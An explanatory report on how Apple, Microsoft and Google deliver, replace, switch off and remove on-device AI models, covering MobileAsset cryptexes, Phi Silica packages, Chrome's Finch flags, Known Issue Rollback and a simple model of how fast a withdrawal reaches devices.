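The system service MobileAsset downloads and stores the models, along with other optional files such as languages for offline translation. The Eclectic Light Company's *Cryptexes, AI and Creedence Clearwater Revival* (2025) traced this process in the logs of a Mac running macOS 15.5. The models arrived as cryptexes, which are sealed disk images that each contain a small file system. At startup, the Mac checked each image's signed manifest and verified a hash that would reveal any change to the contents before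 attaching the image to its main file system. It attached all 23 images, 7.2 GB in total, in 0.78 seconds.

The file names suggest that one image holds the main language model and others belong to single features, such as mail replies or proofreading. The log entry for a feature that rewrites text in a concise tone implies a size of about 46 MB. Fixing a fault confined to one feature might therefore require a much smaller download than fixing a fault in the main model.

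By macOS 26.2, Apple had added ten images and removed five, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Which cryptexes does macOS Tahoe load?* (2026). Judging by their names, the removed images included a safety filter and a tool for ranking messages by urgency. Apple may have moved those functions elsewhere, but it evidently removes individual parts of its AI system between releases.

In the macOS 15.5 log, the AI images have the same compilation time as the system's own images. The Eclectic Light Company took this as a sign that the AI images arrived with the system update, but the time could instead be when the software that attaches the images was compiled. Apple's instructions to developers are better evidence that it ties its models to system releases.

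### A new model in iOS 26.4

Apps use the system model through Apple's Foundation Models framework. In February 2026, Apple's *Foundation Models updates* announced a new on-device model that was better at following instructions and using tools. It told developers that the model changes "when a person updates to iOS 26.4", and that the same applies to iPads, Macs and the Vision Pro headset. In June, Apple announced another change for version 27.

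| System version | Main language model on the device |
|---|---|
| 26.0 to 26.3 | The original version 26 model |
| 26.4 and later releases of version 26 | The model announced in February 2026 |
| 27 | AFM 3 Core, with AFM 3 Core Advanced on the most capable devices |

The names in the last row come from Tom's Guide's *If your Mac is suddenly running out of space after macOS 27*. The more advanced model needs recent hardware. Of the iPhones on sale in June 2026, only the iPhone 17 Pro models and the iPhone Air could run it, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Most Powerful On-Device AI Now Requires iPhone 17 Pro* (2026).

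If Apple found that the 26.4 model dropped the word "not" from messages, it would normally put a corrected model in the next system update. Anyone who put off that update would keep the faulty model. A phone still on 26.2 would have a different model, which Apple would have to test separately.

Apple may not need to move every user to version 27 to correct a model. The Eclectic Light Company noted that at the end of October 2026 Apple released macOS 27.2 together with updates for two older systems, 26.7.2 and 15.8.2. A release like 26.7.2 could presumably contain a corrected model, although Apple's list of model changes includes no example of this after 26.4.

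App developers can tell which model version an Apple device is using from its system version, an advantage over Chrome, where a website can't find out the model version. Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions* includes code that checks for system version 26.4 and chooses a suitable prompt. A developer could use the same check to turn off a feature on systems with a faulty model. Apple also suggests keeping prompts on a server, so a developer could try to work around the fault with a new prompt before users update anything.

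Developers can't keep an earlier model on an updated device, so Ravi advises them in *On-device model capabilities, limits, and versioning* to test their apps against each new model.

### Why Apple's adapters had to change with the model

In version 26, developers could train adapters to specialise Apple's model, for example to write in a company's house style. According to Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, each adapter works with only one version of the model. This is because an adapter adjusts one particular set of weights.

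Each new model version created a lot of work for developers, who had to retrain their adapters and test them again for quality and safety. Training required a Mac with at least 32 GB of memory or a Linux machine with suitable graphics chips. Apple recommended 100 to 1,000 examples for a basic task and at least 5,000 for a complex one.

Developers also had to keep older adapters available for people who hadn't updated. An app with three specialised tasks and users on two model versions would need six adapters. At about 160 MB each, they would take up 960 MB on the developer's server, although each user would download only three.

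Apple changed the base model once during the version 26 test period and issued a new training toolkit to match. Its final toolkit covers all of version 26, even though Apple changed the model again in 26.4. It is unclear how adapters trained with that toolkit worked on the later model.

Apple ended support for adapters in version 27 of its operating systems. In *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer asked when a new toolkit would appear, and someone who evidently worked for Apple replied that the company no longer supported adapters "as of OS 27".

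Apple can now replace its model without making outside developers retrain adapters for it. But some developers may instead include complete models in their apps, and a correction to Apple's system model wouldn't change those models. Apple made including them easier in version 27 by letting its framework work with other companies' models.

### What Apple can change from its servers

In autumn 2025, some buyers of the new iPhone 17 models and the iPhone Air couldn't download the Apple Intelligence models. Neither turning the features off and on nor installing iOS 26.0.1 helped. In early October, the downloads began to work without another system update. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Issue on iPhone 17 and iPhone Air Models Now Fixed* (2025) attributed this to a change on Apple's servers.

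Apple never commented publicly, so the cause remains uncertain. iDrop News wrote that Apple had probably adjusted the download's availability or authentication settings. heise online's *Apple fixes Apple Intelligence problem with iPhone 17* suggested that the problem might have come from adapting the model to the phones' new A19 chip.

Apple could evidently let phones download a model without first updating their software. It could presumably also stop offering a faulty model to phones that didn't yet have it. The fault provides much less evidence about Apple's control over installed copies, because the affected phones had no working models to replace or delete.

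In an earlier outage, in June 2025, Apple Intelligence stopped working for people testing iOS 26 and other unreleased systems. MacRumors' *It's Not Just You* (2025) cited a developer who had noticed a recent change to Apple's servers, and the service recovered minutes after the article appeared. Apple Intelligence also uses cloud models, so the outage may not have affected the models on people's devices.

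Apple may be able to replace installed weights between system releases. MacRumors' *Save 7GB of iPhone Storage Just by Toggling This Switch* reports that MobileAsset can update models without a full system update, and The Eclectic Light Company also considers separate updates possible. An error message in *Foundation Model Framework*, another developer forum thread, shows that the model failed to answer because a separate set of files named "Overrides" was missing. The name suggests that Apple can send exceptions to its normal configuration, but it doesn't show what those files can change.

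Apple can therefore probably use MobileAsset to send an emergency replacement. But in both model changes Apple has announced to developers since version 26 came out, the new model arrived with a system update.

### Background Security Improvements

Apple can deliver some security fixes between ordinary system updates through small patches called Background Security Improvements. It first used them publicly in March 2026 to fix WebKit, the software that displays web pages in Safari, according to TidBITS's *Apple Relaunches Background Security Improvements with WebKit Patch* (2026).

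Apple's *Background Security Improvements support* lists Safari, WebKit and other critical system libraries as examples of what the patches can fix, but doesn't mention AI models. Apple says its previous system, Rapid Security Responses, changed cryptexes, the same type of sealed disk image that holds the models. But Apple was describing images for system components and apps, which it stores beside the device's start-up files. MobileAsset manages the model images separately, on the Mac's data volume.

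Apple's documents don't establish that Background Security Improvements can deliver new model weights. A patch might still help by changing a system library that runs a model or filters its answers, but this is an inference.

Even then, many devices would not get the patch. Apple issues new patches only for the latest system versions, and users can turn off automatic installation or remove a patch afterwards. Users who refuse a patch get the same fix in a later system update.

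Apple documented a remote rollback for Rapid Security Responses. Each patch came with an "antipatch" that could restore the original files, and Apple could remove the most recent patch through automatic software updates. Devices could also offer to remove a patch if certain apps started crashing much more often. Like AICore's automatic safeguard, this crash check would miss a model that ran smoothly but gave wrong answers.

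### Going back to an earlier model

An iPhone installs a version of iOS only if Apple's servers approve, or "sign", that installation. Apple normally stops signing an old version soon after it releases a newer one. Once Apple stops signing iOS 26.3, someone who has installed 26.4 can't go back to get the previous model.

If Apple wanted to restore that model, the simplest way would be to put the old weights in a new system release and wait for people to install it, as it would with a corrected model. Apple is generally less restrictive about installing older systems on Macs, so a Mac owner may have more options.

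The signing rule can also help Apple withdraw a faulty model. Once Apple stops signing the release that contains it, people who have installed the corrected release can't go back.

During an update, a device may hold both the old and new models. Apple warns that storage use can temporarily exceed its stated limits while new models download and the system removes older ones. Apple doesn't describe a way to switch back during that period, whereas Google says AICore keeps a copy of the old model for three days so that it can.

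### What happens to the files when a user turns the features off

Before version 27, users could turn off Apple Intelligence with one switch, but accounts differ on what then happened to the models. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Enabling or Disabling Apple Intelligence* (2026) says that turning off Apple Intelligence automatically removes the models. According to MacRumors, MobileAsset deleted unused models only when the device needed more space.

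Users' experiences fit the MacRumors account better. In *Can I delete two cryptex files associated with Apple Intelligence* (2025), a Mac owner had turned off every option and still found four model files totalling about 6 GB. People in a MacRumors forum thread started by Svetlin remembered getting the space back on phones running iOS 18 and iOS 26. One iPad owner had removed the models by filling the tablet with music and then deleting the music. The models may therefore disappear quickly from a device with little free space but stay for months on a laptop with a half-empty drive.

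iOS 27 no longer has the single switch. Engadget's *How to disable or restrict your iPhone's Apple Intelligence features* directs people to separate settings for message summaries, writing tools and other features. Help Net Security's *RemoveMacAI turns off Apple Intelligence on macOS 27 and deletes its models* (2026) reports that the Mac switch has gone too. Tom's Guide still gives instructions for using one, but these probably describe an earlier version.

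In iOS 27, the models usually remain after a user turns off the features, according to Engadget's *How much storage does Apple Intelligence use on your iPhone?*. Some people have reported that the phone deletes unused files when storage runs very low. Keeping files after the features are turned off isn't entirely new, but users no longer have the main switch that could make all the models eligible for deletion.

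Changing Siri's language can remove most of the Apple Intelligence models from an iPhone. Apple Intelligence requires Siri and the device to use the same supported language, so choosing a different version of English can make the phone ineligible. When the technology site GSMArena tried English (South Africa), the storage used by Apple Intelligence fell to around 100 MB after a restart, according to Business Today's *Apple Intelligence is eating 15GB on your iPhone*. The phone apparently deletes models that it can no longer use. Apple might be able to trigger the same deletion by changing the eligibility rules, but there is no public evidence that it can do so remotely.

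RemoveMacAI, a free tool from an independent developer, deletes about 12 GB of models from a Mac through Apple's own asset service, without changing protected system files. It also blocks future model downloads by directing them to a closed port on the Mac. macOS can therefore already delete the models without a system update, although in this case the owner has to run the tool and approve new settings.

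The tool depends on settings that Apple marked as outdated in macOS 26.4. They still worked in 27.0.1, according to Business Today's *Mac storage running low?*, but the tool could stop working if Apple disables them in a later release.

### Models that apps supply

App developers can deliver their own models through Background Assets, a framework for downloading large files separately from the app. Apple recommended it for adapters, so that each device would download only the adapter that matched its system model. A developer could presumably also use it to replace a complete model without publishing a new version of the app.

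Core AI, which Apple introduced with version 27, runs models that developers supply. Apple's *Integrating on-device AI models in your app with Core AI* explains that the app loads a model file and the device "specialises" it, preparing a copy optimised for its hardware. The device caches that copy, and the app can delete the original file to save space.

The specialised copy works only with the exact system version that produced it. In *Specialized models across OS updates*, an Apple engineer confirmed that even an update from 27.1 to 27.2 makes the copy unusable. The app then needs the original file to prepare another copy, and has to download that file again if it has deleted it.

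A system update could occasionally withdraw a model by accident. Suppose a developer discovers a fault in a model and removes the file from its server. A phone with only the specialised copy can keep using the faulty model until the next system update, after which the app can't prepare a new copy because the original is no longer available. If the original is still on the phone, the app can specialise the same faulty model again.

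According to the same engineer, a specialised copy has to be deleted through the app, so users can't remove it separately in Settings. As with Google Play's AI packs, the developer must have already prepared the app to delete the copy or must publish an update. Apple's *Getting started with Core AI* also offers developers ready-converted models from the research community, so several apps on one phone could contain the same faulty weights.

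## How Windows services models as separate components

Microsoft updates the AI models in Windows about once a month. Phi Silica, its small language model, has its own update and version number, but a computer must have the latest general Windows update before it can install a new version. Apple's announced model changes, by contrast, came with new releases of the whole operating system.

### What the AI components contain

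The models come with Copilot+ PCs, Microsoft's name for Windows computers with a fast enough neural processing unit (NPU), a chip designed for AI. Microsoft calls the models and their supporting software "AI components". According to Microsoft's *Windows Copilot+ AI components*, the supporting software consists of runtimes and layers that adapt the calculations to each type of chip. An update to a component might therefore change this software without changing the model's weights.

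Phi Silica summarises and rewrites text for Windows and for apps from other developers. It takes up more than 2.5 GB, according to Punto Informatico's *Windows 11 avrà un pulsante per disinstallare i modelli AI*. Other components generate pictures, separate the subject of a photo from its background, or fill the gap left by an object deleted from an image. Microsoft describes four components on its page for the public, but its release list has nine, as Notebookcheck's *Windows 11 ships nine AI components, you can delete one* reported in August 2026.

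Microsoft delivers Phi Silica and the image tools in separate updates. Image Search, Content Extraction, Semantic Analysis and Settings Model come in the cumulative update, which also contains Windows' security fixes. Microsoft's *July 28, 2026—KB5101684 (OS Builds 26200.8973 and 26100.8973) Preview* (2026) lists new versions of all four. A user can't install the security fixes in a cumulative update without also installing the models.

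People who install Windows updates from a downloaded file get everything at once. Windows Latest reported in January 2026 that these files had grown from under 800 MB to between 4 and 5 GB because they include the AI models by default.

### Why the packages differ by chip

Microsoft publishes separate Phi Silica packages for computers with Intel, AMD and Qualcomm chips. It doesn't explain why, but the likely reason is that each company's NPU works differently.

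Microsoft's *Windows Execution Provider components* (2026) describes the software that handles these differences. An execution provider takes a model in a common format, divides up its calculations and selects suitable code for the chip. Qualcomm's provider, for example, rebuilds the model as a graph of operations that Qualcomm's hardware can run. Microsoft presents execution providers as a way to run a single model on many kinds of hardware. Image Transform, which fills in backgrounds, comes as one package for all Copilot+ PCs, while Phi Silica has three versions. Microsoft probably prepares Phi Silica for each NPU in advance to make it faster or save power, but this is an inference.

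Separate packages allow Microsoft to change the model on only one company's chips. According to Microsoft's update history, it released a new version of Phi Silica only for Intel computers on 13 January 2026, and a newer version only for AMD and Qualcomm computers on 29 January. Microsoft described the Intel release only as new, so it is unclear whether it corrected a fault. If Phi Silica dropped the word "not" from messages only on Intel computers, Microsoft could fix the fault by replacing only the Intel package. A fault in the original weights would require three new packages, one for each company's chips.

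Microsoft also updates the execution providers on their own schedule. On 28 October 2025 it released new ones for Intel and AMD chips, but it didn't update Phi Silica that month. Because the runtime affects a model's answers, Phi Silica could conceivably have behaved differently that November with the same weights.

### One update, step by step

Microsoft's *KB5124880* (2026) covers the August 2026 release of Phi Silica for Intel computers, version 1.2608.951.0. Windows Update automatically downloads and installs this release on Copilot+ PCs that run Windows 11 version 24H2 or 25H2 and already have the latest cumulative update for that version. The new package replaces the previous one, KB5121638, and appears in the update history in Settings with its version number and the type of chip.

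Requiring the latest cumulative update could delay an urgent correction. A laptop that has missed a month of Windows updates has to install the cumulative update first, even if the new model is ready to download.

Microsoft stopped updating the Home and Pro editions of version 24H2 on 13 October 2026, while the Enterprise and Education editions continue to get security updates. A Home or Pro computer that stays on 24H2 can't install newer cumulative updates, so it would presumably keep its last version of Phi Silica until its owner upgraded Windows.

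### How often the models change

Microsoft released Phi Silica updates for Windows versions 24H2 and 25H2 on 13 dates between 25 April 2025 and 30 April 2026, at intervals of 16 days to nine weeks. Some releases were for only one or two types of chip, so a Qualcomm computer could have received 12 updates, and an Intel or AMD computer could have received 11. Chrome seems to update its model less often, judging by the months-old version on Hanff's new profile.

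Microsoft's release list gives the date, version and article number of each update, but finding out what changed is much harder. Windows Latest saw no difference after the updates and found no detailed notes. If Phi Silica gave worse medical summaries in March than in February, a user couldn't tell from Microsoft's notes whether the weights, the runtime or a safety filter had changed.

Computers with different versions of Windows can also have different models. In March and April 2026, computers with version 26H1 got the Phi Silica release that 24H2 and 25H2 computers had received a month earlier. The first separate Image Creation package reached 24H2 and 25H2 computers in July and 26H1 computers in August, according to Microsoft's *KB5124895* (2026). If Microsoft found a serious fault in the month between the two releases, it could keep the faulty version off 26H1 computers.

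### Which components users can remove

On a Copilot+ PC, users can remove only the Image Creation component, which generates pictures from written descriptions. Microsoft added the option in the July preview update, where it called the component "Image Generation". Notebookcheck reported that the August cumulative update brought the option to all Copilot+ PCs running version 24H2 or 25H2, but not to those running 26H1.

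| Component | How Microsoft delivers it | Can users remove it from a Copilot+ PC? |
|---|---|---|
| Image Creation | Separate packages since July 2026 | Yes, on 24H2 and 25H2 |
| Phi Silica | Separate packages for each type of chip | No |
| Image Processing | Separate packages for each type of chip | No |
| Image Transform | One separate package for all chips | No |
| Image Search, Content Extraction, Semantic Analysis, Settings Model | Inside the cumulative update | No |
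| Execution providers | Separate packages for each type of hardware | No |

Image Creation became removable on the day it first appeared as a separate package. Microsoft's *KB5121636* (2026), the notes for the AMD version, confirms that this package replaced no earlier one. The timing makes sense because Windows installs and removes software in packages. It would need special code to remove one model from a shared package and leave the others in place.

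However, for users to be able to remove a component, Microsoft has to allow the removal as well as package the component separately. Microsoft's release list contradicts Notebookcheck's suggestion that users can't remove the other components because they aren't packaged separately. Phi Silica has had its own updates since at least April 2025. Image Creation also has its own package on version 26H1, but Notebookcheck found no option to remove it there. Notebookcheck noted that Windows can log a specific event when someone tries to remove an AI component that isn't removable, so Windows evidently distinguishes between removable and non-removable components.

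Users who can't remove Phi Silica can still go to "Text and image generation" in the privacy settings and stop individual apps from using local models, but this leaves the weights on the disk. They can also remove Recall, which saves regular snapshots of the screen, through a separate list of Windows features.

### Conflicting reports about Phi Silica

Reports that users could uninstall Phi Silica first appeared around the start of June 2026. Pureinfotech's *Windows 11 is finally getting an uninstall button for AI models* described a hidden settings page in a test version of Windows, build 26300.8553. The page showed each model's size, version and total usage, and Phi Silica had an "Uninstall" button. Kundu pointed out in *Windows 11 may soon let you uninstall the AI models* that Pureinfotech had to switch the page on by hand.

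The button later appeared in test versions much closer to public release. Brink, in *System Uninstall AI Components on Windows 11 PC*, found it in build 26200.8968, slightly earlier than the July preview (build 26200.8973). Using it required an administrator account and a restart. When Microsoft published the July preview, it announced the removal of Image Creation but didn't mention Phi Silica.

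Microsoft's transparency note for Phi Silica offers a possible explanation. Microsoft had extended the model to computers that don't qualify as Copilot+ PCs, where it runs on a graphics processor. Windows downloads the model to those computers on demand, and the user can remove it in Settings under "AI components", whereas on Copilot+ PCs the system manages it. Allan (2026), in *Microsoft might be trimming AI excesses, but make no mistake*, reported on 11 June that Microsoft was bringing Copilot+ features to computers with fast enough Nvidia graphics processors, so it was preparing this change at about the time the button appeared.

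The testers may therefore have found a button that Microsoft intended for computers with graphics processors. Alternatively, Microsoft may have tested removing Phi Silica from Copilot+ PCs and decided not to release the feature. The press reports linked the button to Copilot+ PCs, which favours the second explanation, but they didn't identify the chips in the test computers.

The best evidence suggests that, as of December 2026, users can remove Phi Silica from a computer that runs it on a graphics processor, but not from a Copilot+ PC. The evidence about Copilot+ PCs dates from August, and Microsoft could have changed its position since. Releasebot's *Windows Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of Microsoft's announcements up to 19 November, lists no such change, but it omits the details of several updates to AI components. Version 26H2 of Windows, which came out in September,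 shares its monthly updates with 25H2, so its users can probably remove Image Creation too.

Microsoft says Copilot+ PCs and computers that run Phi Silica on a graphics processor use the same model weights. A fault in those weights would affect both, but the monthly Phi Silica packages are only for Copilot+ PCs. The transparency note doesn't explain how a computer with a graphics processor would get a corrected model, though its owner could delete the faulty one.

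### Earlier versions and removed components

Microsoft's notes for the August Phi Silica update include no instructions for returning to the previous version. If a new version were worse than the old one, Microsoft could probably republish the old weights under a higher version number, as Google might in Chrome. Microsoft can also switch off faulty Windows changes remotely with a system called Known Issue Rollback, but turning off new code is different from restoring several gigabytes of old weights.

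Models inside cumulative updates are a partial exception. An administrator can remove the latest cumulative update with DISM, a command-line tool for managing Windows packages. This might restore the previous version of Image Search, for example, but it would also remove that month's security fixes.

App developers can't choose an older Phi Silica either. Microsoft advises them to build in a switch that quickly turns off their own features if Phi Silica proves unsafe. It also recommends that they plan for disabling or updating the model, but developers can only disable it, because Microsoft controls the updates.

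It isn't clear whether a component can come back after a user removes it. Notebookcheck found no Microsoft page that answers the question. Microsoft's *KB5124884* (2026), the notes for the August Image Creation update, says that Windows installs the update automatically and that it replaces the July package. The notes mention no exception for computers where the user has removed the component. Windows might skip these computers, since there is nothing left to replace, or it might install the whole component again.

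Phi Silica is more likely to return on a computer with a graphics processor. Windows downloads the model on demand on such computers, so an app that requests it could presumably start a new download, much as a website can in Chrome.

Microsoft could presumably also delete Image Creation by running the existing removal code in a future update, as Google could in Chrome. Microsoft documents no remote command for deleting it, but it does replace models almost every month.

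### Models from Foundry Local and Windows ML

Microsoft also provides ways to run models that aren't part of Windows. One is Foundry Local, which downloads models from a catalogue when a user or an app asks for them, then runs them on the computer. Many are open-weight models from other companies. None of the nine entries in Microsoft's component list covers these models, which suggests that Windows Update neither replaces nor deletes them. Microsoft could remove a faulty model from the catalogue, but the user or the app would probably have to delete any copy already on the computer.

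Windows ML is a runtime for models that developers supply. The developer decides when to change the weights, while Microsoft delivers the execution providers through Windows Update. Microsoft lists older provider releases only as a record, so developers may not be able to return to one that worked better with their app. The components can also depend closely on each other. For example, Microsoft specifies a single version, 25.10.13.09, in the graphics requirements for one of AMD's providers.

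Controlling the providers gives Microsoft little power to stop a faulty model in someone else's app. When a chip can't accelerate a calculation, Windows automatically moves it to another processor that can handle it. If Microsoft withdrew a provider, the app would probably run more slowly but keep giving the same bad answers.

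## How vendors switch a feature off without deleting the model

A vendor can disable an AI feature with a remote flag and leave the model on the device. Google and Microsoft have described using such flags in ordinary software, through Finch in Chrome and Known Issue Rollback in Windows. Both systems are older than the AI models in those products.

### How Finch works

Finch is Google's internal name for Chrome Variations, which turns browser features on or off for everyone or for a chosen share of users. According to Chrome for Developers' *Understand Chrome Variations*, Chrome contacts a dedicated Google server every 30 minutes and each time it starts. It sends its version number and operating system, and receives a settings file in return. Code from Chromium (2014) checks Google's digital signature on the file. (Chromium dates each source file from its creation, but its developers keep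 revising the code.)

When Chrome starts, it applies the settings already saved on disk (Chromium, 2012) and keeps them until it closes, so new settings take effect only after a restart. On a laptop that has been off for a month, Chrome would probably run for one whole session on the old settings and apply the new ones the next time it starts.

The settings file lists features to enable and disable. Under the Chromium (2012) format, Google can limit an instruction to certain versions of Chrome, countries, operating systems or types of processor. It can also mark an instruction as a "best effort" or "critical" kill switch. A best effort kill switch might put a badge on Chrome's menu to suggest a restart. A critical one, which the developers reserve for very serious emergencies, may show a timed restart prompt that the user can't dismiss.

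The version of the on-device model isn't among the conditions Google can set. The imaginary vendor in the earlier example turned off summaries only on devices with version 7 of its model. To do the same, Google would need code in Chrome that compared the installed model's version with a number in the settings file. The file format allows such a number, but it is unclear whether Chrome has the code. Without it, Google would have to turn the feature off for people with good models too.

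Chromium's guidelines require a flag for every new API that websites can use. They exempt anything delivered through the Component Updater, because Google can replace a bad component. Gemini Nano's weights appear to be exempt, but the APIs that use them need flags.

Chrome's Prompt API lets a website send any request to the on-device model. Chrome for Developers' *The Prompt API* (2025) lists it as available to websites from Chrome 148. Google's release announcement, *Intent to Ship* (Bogadi, 2026), gives its name in Finch, Chrome's system for controlling features remotely, as AIPromptAPIMultimodalInput. Google can therefore presumably switch off at least part of the API remotely. The name refers to image and audio input, so text requests might need a separate flag.

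### How Known Issue Rollback works

When Microsoft's programmers fix an ordinary bug in Windows, they usually keep the old code alongside the new. Windows checks a setting to decide which to run, and normally runs the new code. If the fix causes a serious problem, Microsoft changes the setting remotely and Windows goes back to the old code. The original bug returns, but *Known Issue Rollback* (Vernon, 2021), a post on Microsoft's blog, explains that it is usually milder than the new one.

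Microsoft sends the changed setting through Windows Update and says consumer devices install it within 24 hours, though they may need to restart before it takes effect. A computer that never connects to Windows Update doesn't get it, and an employer that manages its own updates has to apply the rollback itself.

Vernon describes a case from April 2020, when an update stopped some games from running because Windows no longer recognised content that players had bought. Microsoft staff noticed about a dozen complaints on social media on 27 April. By 29 April they had found the faulty change, and at 10 p.m. that day they began rolling it back. By 6 p.m. the next day, 145 million devices had the new setting, and 236 million had it by 3 May.

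Only about 170,000 devices had installed the faulty update when Microsoft found the cause. Nearly all the others received the rollback as a precaution, so the larger figures measure how widely the setting spread rather than how many broken computers Microsoft repaired. The fault was also easy to recognise because the games wouldn't start, whereas users might take much longer to notice that a model sometimes drops the word "not".

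Microsoft doesn't use Known Issue Rollback for security fixes, because the old code is often easier to attack. If Microsoft classed a correction to an AI model's safety filter as a security fix, and the correction made the filter block harmless requests, Microsoft would need another way to undo it.

### Can Known Issue Rollback apply to AI components?

Known Issue Rollback probably can't restore an earlier version of Phi Silica. Microsoft describes it as a way to reverse changes to Windows code and doesn't mention AI components. It needs both the old and new versions on the device, so Windows would have to keep two copies of the model, but each new Phi Silica package replaces the previous one.

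Microsoft might still be able to switch off a feature that uses its Phi Silica model. Suppose an update adds a button for summarising messages. If Microsoft has kept the old code, which has no button, rolling back to it would remove the button and leave Phi Silica on the disk. Microsoft says that most code changes in its monthly updates support rollback, but it doesn't list the AI features among them.

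### On by default or off by default

A company that wants a remote switch has to decide whether the feature is on or off by default, because the default applies to any device that has never reached the server. A feature that is on by default stays on until an instruction turns it off, while one that is off by default stays off until the server permits it.

Google prefers the second design for risky features. Finch "doesn't reach 100% of users", partly because some employers block it, according to Chrome for Developers' *What is a Chrome Finch experiment?* (2025). Users it doesn't reach would keep a faulty feature that was on by default. Google therefore used Finch to turn on a change to how Chrome reads web pages, which might have broken existing sites. Google says this approach lets it guarantee that it can disable a feature "for absolutely all users in case of emergency".

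The drawback is that people whose employers block Finch don't get the feature during the trial, even if it works perfectly. The protection also ends once Google is satisfied that the feature is safe, because Google then always turns the feature on in Chrome's own code and ends the Finch instruction. If someone discovers a fault a year later, Google has to use a kill switch, which some devices won't receive.

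The Prompt API seems to have been on by default from its release to websites. Bogadi's rollout plan was to ship it "enabled for all users". Chromium's guidelines also discourage gradual releases of new web APIs, because a site might work on its developer's computer and fail for some visitors. If the Prompt API followed these guidelines, it stays on in any copy of Chrome that doesn't receive a Finch kill switch.

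### A device that already has permission

Google's guarantee can fail even when a feature is off by default, because a laptop may receive permission to use the feature and then go offline before Google withdraws that permission.

Suppose the laptop's copy of Chrome was built in February and last downloaded its settings on 1 March. The owner then takes it to a cabin without internet, and Google withdraws permission on 5 March. When the owner opens Chrome in May, the browser checks whether its stored settings are still valid. Under the rule in Chromium (2022), they expire only if both of these conditions are true:

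- Chrome downloaded them more than 30 days ago.
- Google built this copy of Chrome after that download.

The settings are two months old, but the browser is even older, so the settings remain valid and the feature stays on. An automated test from Chromium (2022) checks that settings downloaded 31 days ago have not expired when the browser was built 32 days ago. Since a laptop without internet doesn't normally get a new version of Chrome, the permission could last indefinitely.

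An end date in the settings wouldn't help. Chrome compares it with the date the server supplied with the settings or the date Google built the browser, whichever is later, and neither date changes while the laptop is offline.

According to code from Chromium (2017), Chrome returns to an earlier set of settings that worked after 25 failed downloads in a row, and uses none after 50. Another Chromium file lists a missing network among the reasons not to request settings at all, so time offline probably doesn't count as a series of failures, though this would need to be checked in the code that counts them.

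The limit matters more for a computer that is online but can't reach Google's settings server, perhaps because of a firewall. If Chrome tried to reach the server every 30 minutes, it would reach 50 failures after 25 hours of use. At the next start it would return to its built-in defaults, and a feature that was off by default would turn off.

If a feature is on by default and Google had already switched it off on that computer, the same limit could turn it back on, because Chrome would discard the kill switch along with the other settings. Four crashes in a row can have the same effect, according to Chromium's *safe_seed_manager.h* (2017).

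Google's guarantee therefore holds for people who never receive Finch settings, the group Google was discussing, but not for a device that gets permission and then loses contact. This hardly matters for most web features, because a browser without internet can't open the sites that a faulty feature would break. But an on-device model can still answer requests offline, for example from a browser extension saved on the laptop.

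### Permissions that expire

A stricter design gives each device permission to use the feature for a fixed period. The software renews the permission whenever it can reach the vendor's server, and turns the feature off if the period runs out. Many streaming services treat downloaded films similarly.

If a permission lasts seven days, an offline copy of the model can run for at most seven days after the vendor stops renewing permissions. For example, suppose a phone on a fishing boat renews its permission at 9 a.m. on Monday, just before the boat loses its signal. At 10 a.m. the vendor discovers that the model drops the word "not" from its summaries and stops renewing permissions. The phone continues to produce faulty summaries until 9 a.m. the following Monday, 6 days and 23 hours after the withdrawal. If the phone had last renewed four days before the withdrawal, the summaries would stop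 after three days.

The boat stays at sea for 21 days, so the crew spend the last 14 without summaries. They would lose summaries for the same 14 days even if the model had no fault, because a phone without a connection can't distinguish a withdrawal from a poor signal. If a vendor makes the permission expire earlier so that faulty copies stop sooner, it also cuts off more people who are simply offline.

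| Length of permission | Longest a faulty model can keep working offline | Days without the feature on a 21-day trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 day | 20 |
| 7 days | 7 days | 14 |
| 30 days | 30 days | 0 |
| No expiry | Until the device reconnects | 0 |

The figures assume that the phone renews its permission just before the trip. Renewing often would help people who lose their connection for short periods. For example, a phone that renewed a seven-day permission every day could go at least six days offline before losing the feature.

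The feature would also stop working everywhere, even on phones with a good connection, if the vendor's server went down for more than a week. If the company went out of business, the feature would stop for good unless someone else took over the renewals. An offline phone has to measure the seven days itself, so a user might extend the permission by setting the clock back, unless the software guards against this.

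It is unclear whether any on-device AI product uses an expiring permission. Chrome has two 30-day rules that resemble one, but neither would reliably stop an offline copy of a model. Chrome's Finch settings can last longer than 30 days if the browser doesn't update. Chrome may also delete Gemini Nano after 30 days if the user no longer meets the eligibility criteria, but someone who used the model every day on a suitable laptop would presumably still meet them without contacting Google.

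### Why other software can still run the weights

A flag affects only the software that checks it. According to Bogadi, an administrator can block Chrome's built-in AI APIs while the browser's other on-device features keep using the model. If the weights were faulty, Google would have to switch off either every feature that used them or the shared code that runs them.

Some users can also overrule a flag. According to Chrome for Developers, most features under Finch's control have an entry on an experimental settings page, chrome://flags, and users can also enable or disable features with a command when they start the browser. In Chromium's code, those commands take precedence over Finch. Someone who knew the name of a disabled feature could probably turn it back on until Google removed its code in a later version.

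A student who had copied the weights into another compatible runtime could keep using them after the vendor had turned off every AI feature in its browser, because that runtime wouldn't check the flag.

An expiring permission has the same weakness if only the vendor's software enforces it. To prevent this, the vendor could encrypt the weights and have its server issue a key that the software discards after seven days. Another runtime couldn't read the file without the key. But the device has to decrypt the weights to use them, so a skilled user with full control of the machine might be able to copy them from memory while the permission was still valid. That copy would work without a key.

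## How long a withdrawal takes to reach most copies

If software checks for updates automatically, its vendor can probably get a small instruction to about half of the installed copies within a day or two and to most of the others within a few weeks. A correction that comes only with a new version of a phone's operating system takes weeks or months. No vendor seems to have published figures for on-device models, so these estimates rest on a simple calculation and on studies of how other software updates spread.

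### A simple model

Devices differ in how often they contact the vendor. A person's main phone may check in every day, a spare tablet once a week, and a computer behind a strict firewall never. The model sorts devices into groups by how often they make contact and adds the groups together:

share withdrawn after t days = sum of w × (1 − e^(−λt)) over all groups

Here w is a group's share of all copies, λ (lambda) is the average number of contacts per device per day, and e is about 2.718. If contacts happen at random times, the chance that a device has made no contact after t days is e^(−λt), and the chance that it has made at least one is 1 − e^(−λt). A device that averages one contact a day still has a 37 per cent chance of making none on a given day, because it checks in several times on some days and not at all on others.

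Suppose that 70 per cent of copies are on devices that make contact once a day on average, 20 per cent on devices that do so once a week, and 10 per cent on devices that never do. These shares are invented to illustrate how the number of copies reached grows over time.

| Days since the instruction | From the daily group | From the weekly group | Total withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 3% | 47% |
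| 7 | 70% | 13% | 83% |
| 30 | 70% | 20% | 90% |

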